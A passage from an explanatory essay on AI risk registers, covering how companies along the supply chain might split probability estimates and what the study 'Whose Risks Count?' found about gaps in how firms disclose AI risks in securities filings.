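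Some disagreements would be easier to settle if each company estimated only the part of the chain it knows about. The research assistant's 10 units are a product of four probabilities. For the register, the regulator could ask the developer for the chance of the dangerous capability and the deployer for the chance that its safeguards fail, then multiply the estimates. The chip maker would no longer have to guess how well the deployer checks its customers. But the deployer would have to estimate how often its safeguards fail in models that have the dangerous capability, so it would still need the developer's test results.

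The figures would also need dates. *CENTRY* proposes updating risk estimates as new evidence arrives. If the developer updated its figure after every test and the deployer did so once a year, their figures could differ for most of the year even if they agreed about the evidence.

### Risks that nobody reports

Removing duplicates can't correct for missing risks, and it can make the omissions more serious. Suppose a second system also carries 10 units, but none of the companies behind it reports them. The actual total is 20. The reports add up to 40, which at least errs on the side of caution, but the total falls to 10 after the regulator removes the duplicates.

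*Whose Risks Count?* gives some idea of how common omissions are. The study compared incidents with the risk warnings that companies file with the US securities regulator. Companies had filed reports both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and had people check samples of the results. An incident counted as disclosed if either the provider or the deployer had warned about that type of risk.

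In half of the 1,901 incidents, the companies involved did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in their next report. Companies that had only provided the system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of cases, compared with 38% for companies that had both provided and deployed it and 24% for those that had only deployed it. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. The researchers use the EU AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer, so the seller of the research assistant would count as a provider.

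To avoid counting incidents twice when it reported results by company, the study divided each incident equally among its deployers, or among its providers if it had found no deployer. An incident with two deployers therefore added half an incident to each company's record, and the total stayed correct. Equal shares work well for this purpose because no company has to pay money based on its share.

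Few of these incidents were close to catastrophic. Many involved driver-assistance systems, false statements by chatbots, or discrimination. Deliberate misuse, the main danger with the research assistant, accounted for 43% of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection but only 8% of the 1,901, mostly because the misuse records often named no company. The study also left out private companies, including OpenAI. The law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors, so they may have legally left out harms to other people.

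Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Only one company warned about AI being used for cyberattacks or weapons at the end of 2022, and 45% did by the third quarter of 2026. But many of the warnings are too general for a register, which would need a probability and a scenario. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match for a chatbot that made things up.

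Omissions are a reason to ask every company for a full report even if the regulator counts each risk only once. Suppose a provider reports 58% of its risks and a deployer reports 24%. If their omissions are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them reports a given risk is

1 − (0.42 × 0.76) ≈ 68%

That is better than relying on either company alone, and reports from the chip maker and the cloud provider would raise the figure further. But companies' omissions are probably related. *Whose Risks Count?* looked at 972 cases in which a company first disclosed a type of AI risk, and 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company within the previous year. Companies seem to warn about the dangers everyone is discussing, so a less familiar one could be missing from all four reports.
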